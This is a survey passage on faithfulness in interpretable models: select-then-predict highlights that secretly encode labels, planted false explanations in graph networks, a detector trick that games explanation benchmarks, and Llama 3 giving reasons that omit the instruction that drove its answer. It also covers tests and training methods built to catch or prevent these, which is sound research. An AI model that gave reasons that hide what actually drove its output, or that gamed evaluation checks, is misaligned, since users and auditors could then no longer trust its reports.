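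Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eleven random numbers per example. In one dataset, the label depends on the first two numbers if the eleventh is negative and on the third to sixth if it isn't, so the eleventh always matters. Across three such datasets, L2X selected the eleventh number in 24% to 62% of examples, and INVASE, another jointly trained method, selected it in 38% to 47%. According to the lemma, a perfectly trained model with a penalty would never select it. They attribute INVASE's higher rates to incomplete training. L2X has a fixed limit instead of a penalty, so it loses nothing by including the eleventh number when there is room for it.

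### Predicting a model's decisions from the mask

To look for codes in models that researchers actually use for text, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict the models' decisions from the masks alone. Its input for each text was just a row of zeros and ones. The table shows the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly. A dash means that training didn't succeed.

| Texts | Random guess | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
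|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from movie reviews | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Full movie reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Reviews of electronics | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| News, four topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Reports of medical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

Almost every result is above chance, and for full movie reviews the decision could be predicted from the masks of Lei and colleagues' design 69% of the time. On both kinds of movie text, electronics and news, the decision was easier to predict from the masks of the two jointly trained models than from those of FRESH. This would be expected if the selector and predictor adapt to each other, because FRESH trains its predictor only after the selection is finished. But FRESH's masks made the decision easier to predict on the medical reports, so the pattern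 isn't consistent.

These numbers are much lower than the 96% from a single pixel, and they have possible explanations other than encoding. People may spread complaints over a whole review but put praise into one sentence, so a mask that only marked the reasons would also look different for the two labels. Beating a random guess is also weak evidence, since a model that makes one decision more often than the others is easier to predict. Jacovi and Goldberg say that the results don't prove that the predictors use the mask to encode the answer. The results show only that nothing in the design prevents it.

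In a second test, they tried to predict the decision from the highlights' length and the number of punctuation marks and capital letters in them. For news, the same measurements of the full text predicted 41.4% of decisions, while those of the highlights predicted between 43.3% and 47.7%, depending on the model. The highlights did better in every comparison, including those on movie reviews, electronics and newsgroup posts, even though a highlight contains only some of the text's punctuation. Selection had made meaningless details more informative about the label, although the differences were often small.

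Jacovi and Goldberg call this kind of explanation a "Trojan explanation", meaning it carries information in a way its readers wouldn't expect. Besides codes in the mask or the punctuation, they mention a default label. If a selector highlights praise in positive reviews and nothing of interest in negative ones, the predictor can label a review negative simply because the highlight contains no praise.

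### Deciding on one word and showing another

A highlight can also misrepresent the decision even when its words are sensible and the predictor processes them in the normal way. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the "dominant selector". They imagine a review by someone who found a movie about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. In the training data, "Iran" happens to be a better sign of a negative review than "disappointed", since people also write "not disappointed". The model wrongly labels the review negative because of "Iran", and would label it positive if the movie were about Hawaii, but the highlight is "disappointed".

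If the selector learned from human highlights, it may favor "disappointed" over the name of a country, because people avoid giving a country as their reason for a bad review. The predictor can then learn to rely on "disappointed" even if the word is useless by itself. Suppose the word appears in as many positive reviews as negative ones, but the selector highlights it only after classifying a review as negative, and 90% of those classifications are correct. When "disappointed" is highlighted, the review is then negative 90% of the time. The predictor learns to treat the word as strong evidence, but the evidence comes from the selector's classification.

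Zheng and colleagues make their own example harder to detect in much the same way. The selector now highlights the three most positive words if the hidden classifier's label is positive, and the three most negative if it is negative, instead of the first one or two words. They add that someone could train a single network to imitate both the classifier and the selector. The result would look like an ordinary select-then-predict model with convincing highlights, but the decision would still come before the selection.

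Encoding the answer in the selected words may do little harm when a review contains only praise, because any selector would highlight much the same words. It can matter more in mixed reviews, such as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a long review of a plastic book holder that is sturdy and does its job, but is rather expensive and has clamps that tend to fall off. One imaginary model highlights only the word "nice" and predicts a positive label. Its predictor saw only that word, so the selector must have weighed the advantages against the drawbacks. A second model highlights several points from the review, so its predictor at least had something to weigh.

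The difference matters to a person who wants to dispute a decision. With the first model, nobody can tell from the highlight whether sturdiness played a part, since the selector read about it and may have relied on it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the hidden process as "predict-select-predict". Only a selector that doesn't know the task could be sure to avoid it, in their view, because it would have to summarize the text without an answer in mind. When they wrote, no model of this type had such a selector. (They propose predicting from the full text first and selecting evidence afterwards.)

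### How a code can start by accident

The lemmas describe the best possible solution but don't explain how training would reach it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* offers an explanation based on the earlier experiment with meaningless selections. The task was to classify beer reviews as positive or negative about aroma. The selector was trained only to pick about 10% of each text, so its choices were essentially random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts.

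The researchers tested whether the fragments contained enough opinion to reveal the label by giving the same fragments to the predictor that had learned from full texts. It got about 58% right, compared with about 50% for guessing.

This comparison is hard to interpret because fragments are out-of-distribution inputs for a predictor that has only seen full reviews, so it might have missed evidence in them. But the researchers also tested the fragment-trained predictor on reviews it hadn't seen in training, and it did poorly. If the fragments had contained real evidence about the aroma, much of what it had learned should have worked on new fragments too. Instead, it had overfitted, learning accidental details of the training examples.

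The poor results on new reviews also limit what the experiment shows. The selections were random, so they contained no code for the predictor to learn. The experiment supports only the first step of the account, that a predictor readily treats meaningless patterns as evidence if they happen to match its training labels.

In the next step, the selector learns from the predictor. For example, full stops appear in nearly every review and have nothing to do with the aroma. Early in training, the selector might by chance pick a full stop in 300 positive reviews and 200 negative ones. In the dataset, a review with a full stop is as likely to be positive as negative. But the predictor receives only what the selector has picked, and 60% of those full stops come from positive reviews, so it starts to treat them as a weak sign of a positive label. Picking a full stop now lowers the loss for positive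 reviews and raises it for negative ones, so the selector might soon pick full stops in 400 positive reviews and 100 negative ones. The figure is then 80%, and the predictor relies on full stops even more.

In the terms of *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, the full stop is independent of the label in the data but becomes dependent on it once the selector has chosen what to keep. Models often learn misleading connections from flawed datasets, but here the selection creates the connection, so it can appear even if the dataset has no such flaw. It can arise unintentionally when both networks are trained with the usual objective.

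A code that develops in this way would also pass the test that the random fragments failed. The trained selector reads each new review in full, works out the likely label and picks or avoids a full stop accordingly, so the predictor would do well on new reviews too. Poor accuracy on new data can therefore reveal that a predictor has memorized noise, but good accuracy doesn't rule out a code.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* gives an example from a trained model. A reviewer described a murky, honey-colored beer with a low head. The model correctly predicted a positive label for the appearance, but it highlighted only a full stop. The paper calls this example cherry-picked, so the example shows that such highlights occur but not how common they are.

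### Irrelevant highlights with the lowest possible loss

The most detailed study of such codes uses graphs instead of text. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of them connected by lines. For example, a molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as lines. As with text, a self-explainable graph network has a selector that picks some of the nodes and a predictor that computes the label from them.

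Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them*, illustrate the problem with graphs made of red and blue nodes. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains exactly one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant. Now take the following model:

- the selector picks the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and the green node otherwise;
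- the predictor outputs "positive" for violet and "negative" for green.

The model is always right, and its explanations never include a red or blue node. A scientist who trusted these explanations would conclude that violet nodes cause positive labels. Swapping the two colors in both parts gives another model that is always right but has the opposite explanations.

The researchers proved that this can happen in general. Their theorem assumes that the input fully determines the label, that the selector marks each node as relevant or irrelevant, with at least one marked relevant, and that every graph contains a set of nodes, one for each label, like the green and violet ones. Under these conditions, a model that highlights only those nodes can reach the lowest possible expected loss. The theorem covers five published designs.

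The proof covers each design's loss. For SMGNN, the loss is the sum of the prediction error, a penalty on the share of nodes selected, and a penalty on relevance scores strictly between 0 and 1. A model that uses the code has no prediction error, has no scores between 0 and 1, and selects one node, the fewest allowed, so no other model can have a lower loss.

An honest explanation usually incurs a larger penalty. In a graph of 100 nodes, with 60 blue, 38 red, one green and one violet, highlighting all the blue nodes adds 0.4 × 60/100 = 0.24 to the loss, where 0.4 is the penalty weight Azzolin and colleagues used for this dataset. Highlighting only the violet node adds 0.4 × 1/100 = 0.004. The penalty is meant to keep explanations short enough to read, but it also rewards the model for leaving out the evidence.

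They extended the result to larger pieces of a graph, which don't all have to appear in every graph. Each graph only needs to contain an irrelevant piece that can stand for its label and is no larger than the real evidence. In text, commas, full stops and words like "the" can serve this purpose, since they appear almost everywhere.

The theorem shows that irrelevant explanations can be optimal, but not that training will produce them. Azzolin and colleagues therefore experimented both with deliberately training models to give irrelevant explanations and with ordinary training.

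### Planted explanations

For the first kind, they chose an irrelevant explanation for each label and added a loss term that pushed the scores of the nodes in that explanation toward 1 and all other scores toward 0. They made graphs from images by dividing each image into small patches, and they made sure each sentence contained exactly one comma and one full stop. These results are for GSAT, one of the designs the theorem covers. The last column shows how well the model's explanations matched the planted ones, where 100 is a perfect match.

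| Task | Planted explanation | Accuracy with ordinary training (%) | Accuracy with planting (%) | Match (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More blue nodes than red? | The green or the violet node | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| Which handwritten digit? | Patches of background | 94.7 | 93.8 | 93.6 |
| Does the molecule cause mutations? | Hydrogen or carbon atoms | 80.6 | 79.6 | 95.0 |
| Is the sentence positive? | The comma or the full stop | 84.0 | 82.6 | 97.2 |

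With the planted explanations, GSAT's accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. Two other designs, SMGNN and DIR, gave similar results, except that SMGNN's explanations on the sentences matched the planted ones with an F1 of only 59.2, apparently because the test sentences were much shorter than those in training. On the digits, planting raised DIR's accuracy from 41.8% to 94.7%, which suggests that a code can be easier to learn than a real explanation.

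The predictor may have received information from the unselected nodes as well as from the choice of nodes. These models multiply a node's numbers by its score instead of removing the node completely, and the researchers counted any node with a score up to 0.1 as unselected. Many small scores could therefore have let some information through. A user who sees only the highlighted nodes would miss this too.

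Planted explanations can also look right. In another experiment, Azzolin and colleagues colored two corner patches of each digit image, with a different color for each digit. The colors stood in for a protected attribute that a model shouldn't use, such as race. The researchers then trained GSAT and SMGNN to highlight the digit and its immediate surroundings, and the explanations matched this target almost perfectly. Both models were at least 99.9% accurate, but swapping the colors for those of other digits cut accuracy to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN. The models depended heavily on a feature that their explanations left out, like the imaginary model that based its decision on "Iran" but highlighted "disappointed". They also used the digit, since blacking it out reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

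This attack requires control over training. A company that sells predictions has that control and may have a motive to hide what its model uses.

### Codes that appeared in ordinary training

In the second kind of experiment, the researchers planted nothing. They trained the models with their normal losses but adjusted the settings to favor short explanations, and some of the models developed codes on their own.

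On the colored graphs, SMGNN reached 98.9% accuracy. In one training run, it highlighted the green and violet nodes for negative graphs and nothing for positive ones. DIR, which had to select 1% of the nodes, reached 98.0%. In one run, it picked the violet node for negative graphs and usually a single blue node for positive ones. GSAT got every graph right and typically highlighted one red node for negative graphs and one blue node for positive ones. One blue node can't show that blue nodes are in the majority, so even with these more reasonable-looking highlights, the selector must have made the comparison.

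The digits and sentences gave mixed results. SMGNN identified 86.8% of the digits, but in the run that Azzolin and colleagues illustrate, it highlighted patches of background. GSAT identified 94.7% and highlighted the digit itself, along with some background. On the sentences, GSAT highlighted everything, which avoided the problem but made the explanation useless.

These experiments don't show how often codes appear in practice. The researchers built the colored graphs to make a code possible, added punctuation to the sentences and pushed the models toward very short explanations. DIR normally selected 60% of a sentence's nodes, but here it could select only 10%. However, the researchers added nothing to the digit images, and developers often want short explanations because they are easier to read.

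A model can also predict well when the words it selects encode the answer instead of the reasons. DIR labeled 82.5% of the sentences correctly, although its explanations were commas and full stops for negative sentences and often words like "the" for positive ones. SMGNN, which highlighted emotional words, labeled 83.0% correctly.

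## Detecting and preventing encoded answers

Researchers needed a precise definition of encoding before they could detect highlights that encode the answer. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) proposed a definition that covers both meaningless highlights, such as a full stop, and relevant highlights that leave out a deciding factor, such as the troponin level.

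### What the selection adds to the words

A highlight shows its reader both the selected words and which positions the selector chose. Puli and colleagues define a highlight as encoding if the choice of positions still helps predict the label when we already know the words.

Let v be a set of positions in the text and x_v the words at those positions. E_v is 1 if the selector chose exactly the positions in v, and 0 if it chose any others. An explanation method encodes if, for some highlights that it really produces,

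P(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v)

The left side is the probability of label y given the highlight. The right side is the probability of y given that the text has those words in those positions, whether or not the selector picked them.

Suppose every review has two words, "very" or "not" followed by "good" or "bad", and all four combinations are equally common. The selector highlights the second word if the review is probably positive and the first word if it is probably negative:

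| Review | Probability of a positive label | Highlight |
|---|---|---|
| very good | 0.9 | good |
| not bad | 0.9 | bad |
| not good | 0.1 | not |
| very bad | 0.1 | very |

Half of the reviews that end in "good" are "very good" and half are "not good", so the probability of a positive label given "good" is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. But the selector highlights "good" only in "very good", so the probability given the highlight is 0.9. The two probabilities differ, which means this selector encodes. It also highlights "bad" as the reason for a positive label.

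A selector that always highlights both words doesn't encode, because its choice never varies. A selector can also vary its choice without encoding. If some reviews began with "awful", it could highlight only that word in those reviews and both words in all others. Knowing that a review begins with "awful" is then enough to work out the choice, so the choice adds no information. A selector that flips a coin doesn't encode either, because the coin flip is unrelated to the label.

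If a method doesn't encode, the two probabilities are equal for almost every highlight. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get". A reader who knows how often reviews with certain words are positive can apply that knowledge to a highlight of those words without knowing how the selector works. The selector also can't have acted on evidence about the label from words outside the highlight.

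A highlight can avoid encoding the answer and still not be useful. For example, always highlighting the second word doesn't encode the answer, but it leaves the probability of a positive label at 0.5. The definition of encoding leaves open whether y is the correct label or a model's prediction. Puli and colleagues point out that researchers often mix these up, and that someone who wants to explain a model has to use the model's predictions as y.

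### A separate judge

ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores come from running the model itself on the highlighted words or on the rest of the text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a model can get excellent scores this way without any better highlights. They added a detector to a BERT classifier that recognizes what kind of input has arrived:

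- for a full text, the original classifier makes the prediction;
- for highlighted words alone, the program gives the label a probability of 1;
- for a text without its highlighted words, the program gives the label a probability of 0.

The trick leaves the predictions and highlights for full texts essentially unchanged. But on movie reviews, it raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65. Random words therefore scored higher with the trick than LIME's highlights did without it (0.38). The trick is similar to the one Slack and colleagues used against LIME, except that it changes the score instead of the explanation.

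EVAL-X, a test by Jethani and colleagues, uses a separate network as the judge. They train it to predict the label from inputs whose parts are each kept or hidden by a coin flip. The pattern of gaps is therefore unrelated to the label, so the judge can learn only from the content. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its output for any set of words is P(y | x_v), the right side of the definition above. If a selector highlights "A very" to signal a negative review, the judge's output should be close to 50%, because both positive and negative reviews begin with those words.

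In practice, the judge must be accurate on a huge number of possible selections. If each word of a 145-word review has a 50% chance of being kept, the training texts contain about 72 words each, and a ten-word highlight almost never appears among them. Puli and colleagues also construct a case in which a badly trained judge gives a perfect score to highlights of pure noise.

Hsia and colleagues then built encodings that even a good judge would fail to detect. One approach, as Puli and colleagues describe it, predicts the label first and then highlights the text that most strongly suggests it, much as in Zheng and colleagues' harder-to-detect example. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," the model predicts a negative label from "not great" but highlights "terrible", which describes the day. The judge also predicts a negative label, because "terrible" usually signals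 one. Hsia and colleagues reported that their encodings could reach the best possible EVAL-X scores.

This does not contradict Puli and colleagues' theorem that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, because the two papers score the judge's output differently. Hsia and colleagues used measures such as accuracy, which depend only on whether the judge favors the right label, so a probability of 0.7 scores the same as 0.99. The theorem uses the average logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the correct label, which is higher for 0.99. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, the accuracy version gave several encoding explanations the same score as the best non-encoding one.

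### Scores that reward an incomplete highlight

The theorem covers only the best possible score, which a short highlight often can't reach. Below that level, an explanation that encodes the answer can score higher than one that doesn't. Puli and colleagues prove this with an example of three yes/no features, which fits the earlier case of the patient with chest pain. Suppose the troponin level, the heart scan and the chest X-ray are each abnormal in half of all patients, independently. If the troponin level is abnormal, the patient's risk matches the heart scan 90% of the time (high if the scan is abnormal, low if it isn't). If the troponin level is normal, the risk matches the X-ray 90% of the time.

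A selector that shows only the relevant image encodes information about the answer in its choice of image. Among all patients with an abnormal heart scan, 70% are at high risk, but among those whose abnormal scan the selector shows, 90% are at high risk.

An older test called ROAR removes the selected features, retrains a network on the rest, and scores the selection higher the worse that network performs. In this example, ROAR gives the encoding selector a perfect score. If the selector shows the heart scan, the network is retrained on only the X-ray and the troponin level, which together predict the risk no better than chance.

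Puli and colleagues also prove that FRESH fails when used as a test, but they describe it as predicting from the unselected features, while Jain and colleagues' original method predicts from the selected ones. The original method would also fail in this example, because the image shown matches the risk 90% of the time and no prediction from all three features can do better.

EVAL-X penalizes the missing troponin level, but not enough. The next table gives the exact scores for this example. A perfect judge scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores ln 0.5 = −0.69.

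| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X (α = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin level and the relevant image | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the relevant image | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always the heart scan | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always the troponin level | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If the explanation may show only one feature, the encoding selector has the best EVAL-X score. STRIPE-X, the test that Puli and colleagues propose instead, corrects this with a penalty:

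STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (information about the label that the selection adds)

The added information is the average mutual information between E_v and y given the selected values. It is zero if the explanation doesn't encode and positive if it does. In the example it is 0.10, so with α = 20 the score drops by about 2.04. To estimate it for real data, Puli and colleagues train a network to predict what the selector chose, with and without the label as an input. If the label improves the predictions, the selection contains information about the label.

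A non-encoding explanation can't score below a fixed threshold, which is −0.69 for two equally common labels. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough α gives the non-encoding one a higher score. But the α needed may grow as the encoding gets weaker, so no single value is sure to work for every encoding explanation. If α is very large, even a small error in the estimated information can give a non-encoding explanation a very low score.

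Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to a language model. They generated 10,000 reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the movie and the words behind its answer, with instructions to list as few words as possible but include all the words it had "looked at". The five most common selections, which covered 8,136 reviews, scored −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

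When the last sentence was "that is it", Llama 3 listed only "hollow", and when it was the instruction to reverse the adjectives, Llama 3 listed only "resplendent". Only the last sentence had changed, so it must have influenced the list, but the list didn't include it. The same omission occurred in more than 70% of the data. The reviews are artificial, and the request for few words may have encouraged the omission, but a reader of these lists would wrongly conclude that only the adjectives mattered.

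### Testing the tests on false explanations

Azzolin and colleagues trained graph networks to give false explanations, such as a comma as the reason for a sentence's label, so they could measure directly how often tests miss them. Each test used up to 50 altered versions of a graph. One kind of test keeps the explanation, alters the rest of the graph, and rejects the explanation if the predicted label changes for any version. Another kind removes the explanation and rejects it if the label stays the same.

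Here are the percentages of false explanations that several tests rejected for GSAT, one of the three network designs. Higher is better.

| Task | Remove the rest | Replace the rest with part of another graph | Remove random connections | Remove the explanation | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More blue nodes than red? | 12 | 3 | 11 | 15 | 49 |
| Which handwritten digit? | 65 | 99 | 99 | 38 | 100 |
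| Does the molecule cause mutations? | 21 | 99 | 70 | 5 | 94 |
| Is the sentence positive? | 51 | 7 | 14 | 19 | 62 |

Each of the older tests makes only one kind of change, so some false explanations pass. One example is the explanation from the model that highlights a green node unless there are more blue nodes than red ones. If we delete everything except the green node, no blue or red nodes remain, so blue nodes still don't outnumber red ones. The model therefore highlights the green node again and makes the same prediction.

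EST, which Azzolin and colleagues propose, keeps the explanation and combines it with any part of the remaining graph:

EST = largest change in the prediction over all graphs that contain the explanation and lie within the original graph

One such graph contains the green node and all the blue nodes but no red ones. The model switches to a positive prediction on this graph, which proves that the green node alone wasn't sufficient. EST runs each altered graph through both the selector and the predictor, so it can detect influences that the guarantee of a select-then-predict design doesn't cover.

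A graph has far too many parts to try them all, so EST tests a random sample. Across the three designs, it rejected between 94% and 100% of the false explanations for digits and molecules, but only 48% or 49% for the colored nodes and between 49% and 62% for the sentences. It may miss so many for the colored nodes because a random sample that thins out red and blue nodes equally usually leaves the same color in the majority. With more samples, its rejection rate rose to about 65%, while the other tests leveled off at around 17% or didn't improve at all. A test that uses the selector's raw scores did slightly better than EST on GSAT's explanations for the colored nodes, rejecting 50% against EST's 49%.

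Among models that Azzolin and colleagues trained normally, EST rejected 2.4% of explanations from one that highlighted the digits and 99.5% from one that highlighted the background. It rejected 4.3% when the highlights were emotional words and 49.5% when they were mostly punctuation and words like "the". A rejection rate of about one half can still reveal that a model gives false explanations if an auditor checks many of its predictions, but a single explanation that passes could easily be false.

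EST can also reject a good explanation, because some altered graphs are out-of-distribution and may change the prediction for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider it worse to trust a false explanation. EST also doesn't reject explanations for including irrelevant parts of the input. When GSAT highlighted everything in the sentences, EST rejected none of its explanations.

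### An adversary that reads the other words

Researchers have also tried to prevent encoding during training. In 2019, Yu and colleagues added a third network, called an adversary, to the select-then-predict design. The adversary tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and training penalizes the selector when it succeeds. If the selector highlights only "A very" and leaves out "pleasant ruby red-amber color", the adversary can use the omitted phrase to predict the label, so the penalty pushes the selector to highlight that phrase.

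This penalizes the selector for hiding evidence but doesn't stop it from using a code. If the selector highlights all the relevant words along with a code, as in the variant that Zheng and colleagues described, the rest contains nothing useful to the adversary. In the chest-pain example, the selector avoids the penalty even though its explanation omits the troponin level. The adversary receives the troponin level and the irrelevant image, which reveal nothing about the risk. The selector gets a perfect ROAR score for the same reason. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* notes that methods of this type sometimes fail, and cites Zheng and colleagues' argument that some of them aren't guaranteed to prevent the problem.

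### A predictor that can't adapt to the selector

A selector and a predictor can develop a code because they train together. REAL-X, a method by Jethani and colleagues, trains them separately. The predictor first learns from random subsets of the input, like the judge in EVAL-X. The selector then learns to find a small subset from which the fixed predictor can still predict the label. Picking a full stop for every positive review no longer helps the selector, because the predictor has learned that full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews.

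With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this predictor outputs the true probability of the label given the selected values. But the selection may still encode the answer, because the theorem about EVAL-X covers only the best possible score, and REAL-X may score lower in order to keep the selection small.

Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X can leave out the feature that determines what it selects. They built images from two colored patches and two photographs, each of a cat or a dog, in which the color determined which photograph the label came from. When REAL-X could select only one of the four patches, it selected that photograph in every image, so its selection never showed the color. In a simulation with yes/no features or random numbers, it made the same kind of incomplete selection for at least 80% of inputs. Separate training can prevent codes made of meaningless features,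 but a tight limit on length still favors leaving out the feature that determined the selection.

### An attacker that looks for meaningless patterns

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* keeps joint training but adds an attacker, a second selector meant to make the predictor answer wrongly. For a negative review, the attacker looks for words that the predictor treats as positive. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can easily find one in a negative review. Training then teaches the predictor to give a probability of 50% for the attacker's selection. As the predictor stops associating the full stop with positive reviews, selecting it no longer helps the selector.

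The paper proves that a successful attacker exists if the pattern is independent of the label in the data and the attacker can learn any rule for selecting words. Either condition may fail in practice. "Terrible" is related to the label even when it describes someone's day, so the proof doesn't cover the encoding that Hsia and colleagues found. It doesn't cover the missing troponin level either, because the images are informative.

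The attacker may find real praise in a negative review, which could teach the predictor to ignore praise. The paper shows that this effect is limited if praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, the same phrase comes equally often from the selector, with a target of 1, and from the attacker, with a target of 0.5. The predictor then outputs (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, which is still positive.

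The researchers tested the method on beer reviews, with three aspects and three highlight lengths. In all nine combinations, the highlights agreed better with human ones, with F1 gains of 0.9 to 9.0 points. The largest gain, from 48.8 to 57.8, was for appearance with about 10% of the text selected. These gains show only that the highlights became more plausible. The attacker's success rate is more direct evidence of whether the highlights encode the answer. The attacker had a very high success rate against an ordinary predictor but only about 50% against one trained with the new method. However, that predictor had trained against the same kind of attacker, so a different kind might still find a pattern. The text experiments also used only one random starting point each.

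### Random values in place of gaps

Many codes depend on gaps that the predictor can recognize. Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, therefore fill them with values drawn at random from the data, so that a hidden feature looks like any other. For each feature, the selector outputs a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

m · (real value) + (1 − m) · (random value)

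This changes smoothly with m, so the two networks can train together with ordinary gradients. The penalty for selecting features starts near zero and grows during training, which lets the model learn to predict accurately before it has to select fewer features.

Ellinson and colleagues tested the method on the same kind of artificial data as Jethani and colleagues, where the sign of the eleventh number determines which other numbers affect the label. If a hidden number becomes 0, a selector can hide the eleventh number whenever it is negative, and the predictor can learn to read the 0 as "negative". Ellinson and colleagues prove that the usual training loss favors this solution over the honest one. Such a selector would leave out the eleventh number half of the time, and that is about what INVASE did:

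| Method | Examples in which it selected the eleventh number | Typical running time |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | about 58% | 3 seconds |
| INVASE | about 51% | 79 minutes |
| REAL-X | 100% | 76 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 5 seconds |

REAL-X does well here because, unlike in the four-patch test, it can select as many features as it needs. Hide&Seek also selected the eleventh number more than 99% of the time when the numbers were strongly correlated.

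Ellinson and colleagues say that leakage is impossible in an idealized version of their method. This version assumes that every mask value is exactly 0 or 1 and that the random replacements fit the selected values (a replacement for "good" in "not good", for example, would have to be a word that often follows "not"). They argue that the predictor's input then has the same distribution as real data, so the predictor can't distinguish real values from replacements. The trained model, however, allows mask values between 0 and 1 and draws each replacement without regard to the other features. A feature with a mask value of 0.4 counts as unselected, although 40% of its real value reaches the predictor.

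The argument also treats the selected set as fixed, whereas a selector chooses it after reading the input. Suppose half of all reviews contain a comma, regardless of label, and the two labels are equally common. A selector that has worked out the label can keep this feature when it matches (a comma for positive, none for negative) and let a random draw replace it otherwise. The feature already matches the label in half of the reviews, and the random draw makes it match in half of the others. The predictor is therefore right 75% of the time from an irrelevant comma, even though it can't tell which commas are real. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with another way of drawing replacements, where a guarantee for fixed selections fails because the selection depends on the data.

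Their evidence is therefore mainly experimental, and it doesn't include text. On real credit-card customer data, with artificial labels that again depended on a deciding feature, Hide&Seek found 87–96% of the relevant features, but 28–39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. It still balanced finding relevant features and avoiding irrelevant ones better than INVASE and REAL-X did.

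## Internal parts of a model as its explanation

A highlight shows which words a predictor received, but not how the predictor used them to reach its prediction. Some researchers therefore look for the explanation in the steps between input and output. They either build a model from parts with readable names or search a trained network for parts that have a recognizable function.

### Networks made of named steps

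A neural module network answers a question by connecting small networks, called modules, each of which has a named task. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, used this design for questions about pictures. For the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", a grammar program produces a layout with these steps:

1. One module marks the red shapes, and another marks the circles.
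2. A third module shifts the marks for the circles upward.
3. A fourth keeps only the places where both sets of marks overlap.
4. A fifth answers "yes" if anything is left.

The layout reads like an explanation, and the network does run the modules in this order. But training rewards only correct final answers, so the "circle" module need not mark circles. The layout also omits a second network, whose answer Andreas and colleagues combined with that of the modules. This network receives only the question, not the picture, and can still answer "brown" when asked the color of a bear.

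Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules perform the operations they are named for. Their networks decided whether a sentence such as "All the dogs are black" is true of a pair of photographs. The layout for this sentence finds the dogs, picks out the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. The researchers supplied correct layouts, so any failure had to come from the modules. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should find. The last column shows how well the modules' choices matched these boxes. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the modules could choose only from boxes that another program had proposed.

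| Version | Correct answers (%) | Match with the experts' boxes (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without modules | 71.7 | – |
| Flexible counting module that sees the image | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Small counting module that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" pretrained on labeled objects | 69.6 | 0.36 |
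| The same, with each module also limited to its own words | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The version with the flexible counting module answered almost as well as the ordinary network, but its modules rarely found the right objects. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet the final count of three was correct. The counting module had access to the image, so it could locate the objects itself. A module that only adds up probabilities can't do that, so "find" has to locate them.

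The last row addresses a problem that also occurs with attention. In the phrase "red car", the numbers that represent "car" may also contain information about "red". The "find" module might then return only red cars, leaving "filter" nothing to do. Limiting each module to its own words improved the match, but even the best version reached only 0.47.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether more faithful modules make a network better at unfamiliar questions. They found no improvement on questions about pictures, but training the modules on their own tasks did help with questions about written passages. When a network that had learned from questions about maximums and "greater than" had to answer questions about minimums and "less than", this training raised its F1 from 32.3 to 78.3.

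### Predicting from concepts

A concept bottleneck model first works out whether certain human concepts apply to the input and then predicts from those concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

y = f(g(x))

In their bird example, x is a photograph and g(x) is a list of 112 scores for attributes such as wing color and beak shape. The second part, f, receives only these scores and outputs one of 200 species. The prediction therefore depends only on the concept scores, just as a select-then-predict model's prediction depends only on the selected words. A user can also correct a wrong score, such as a high score for "black wings" when the wings are red, and let f compute the species again.

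Koh and colleagues compared several ways of training the two parts. When g learned the attributes first and f then learned from g's scores, the model got 24.3% of species wrong. When both learned together, the error was 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. The models got only about 3% of the attributes wrong, so they seemed to provide readable reasons with little loss of accuracy.

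However, a score can contain more information than its name suggests. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all fours and fives from the data and trained g on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained f to tell from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. Neither concept applied to any image, so f should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

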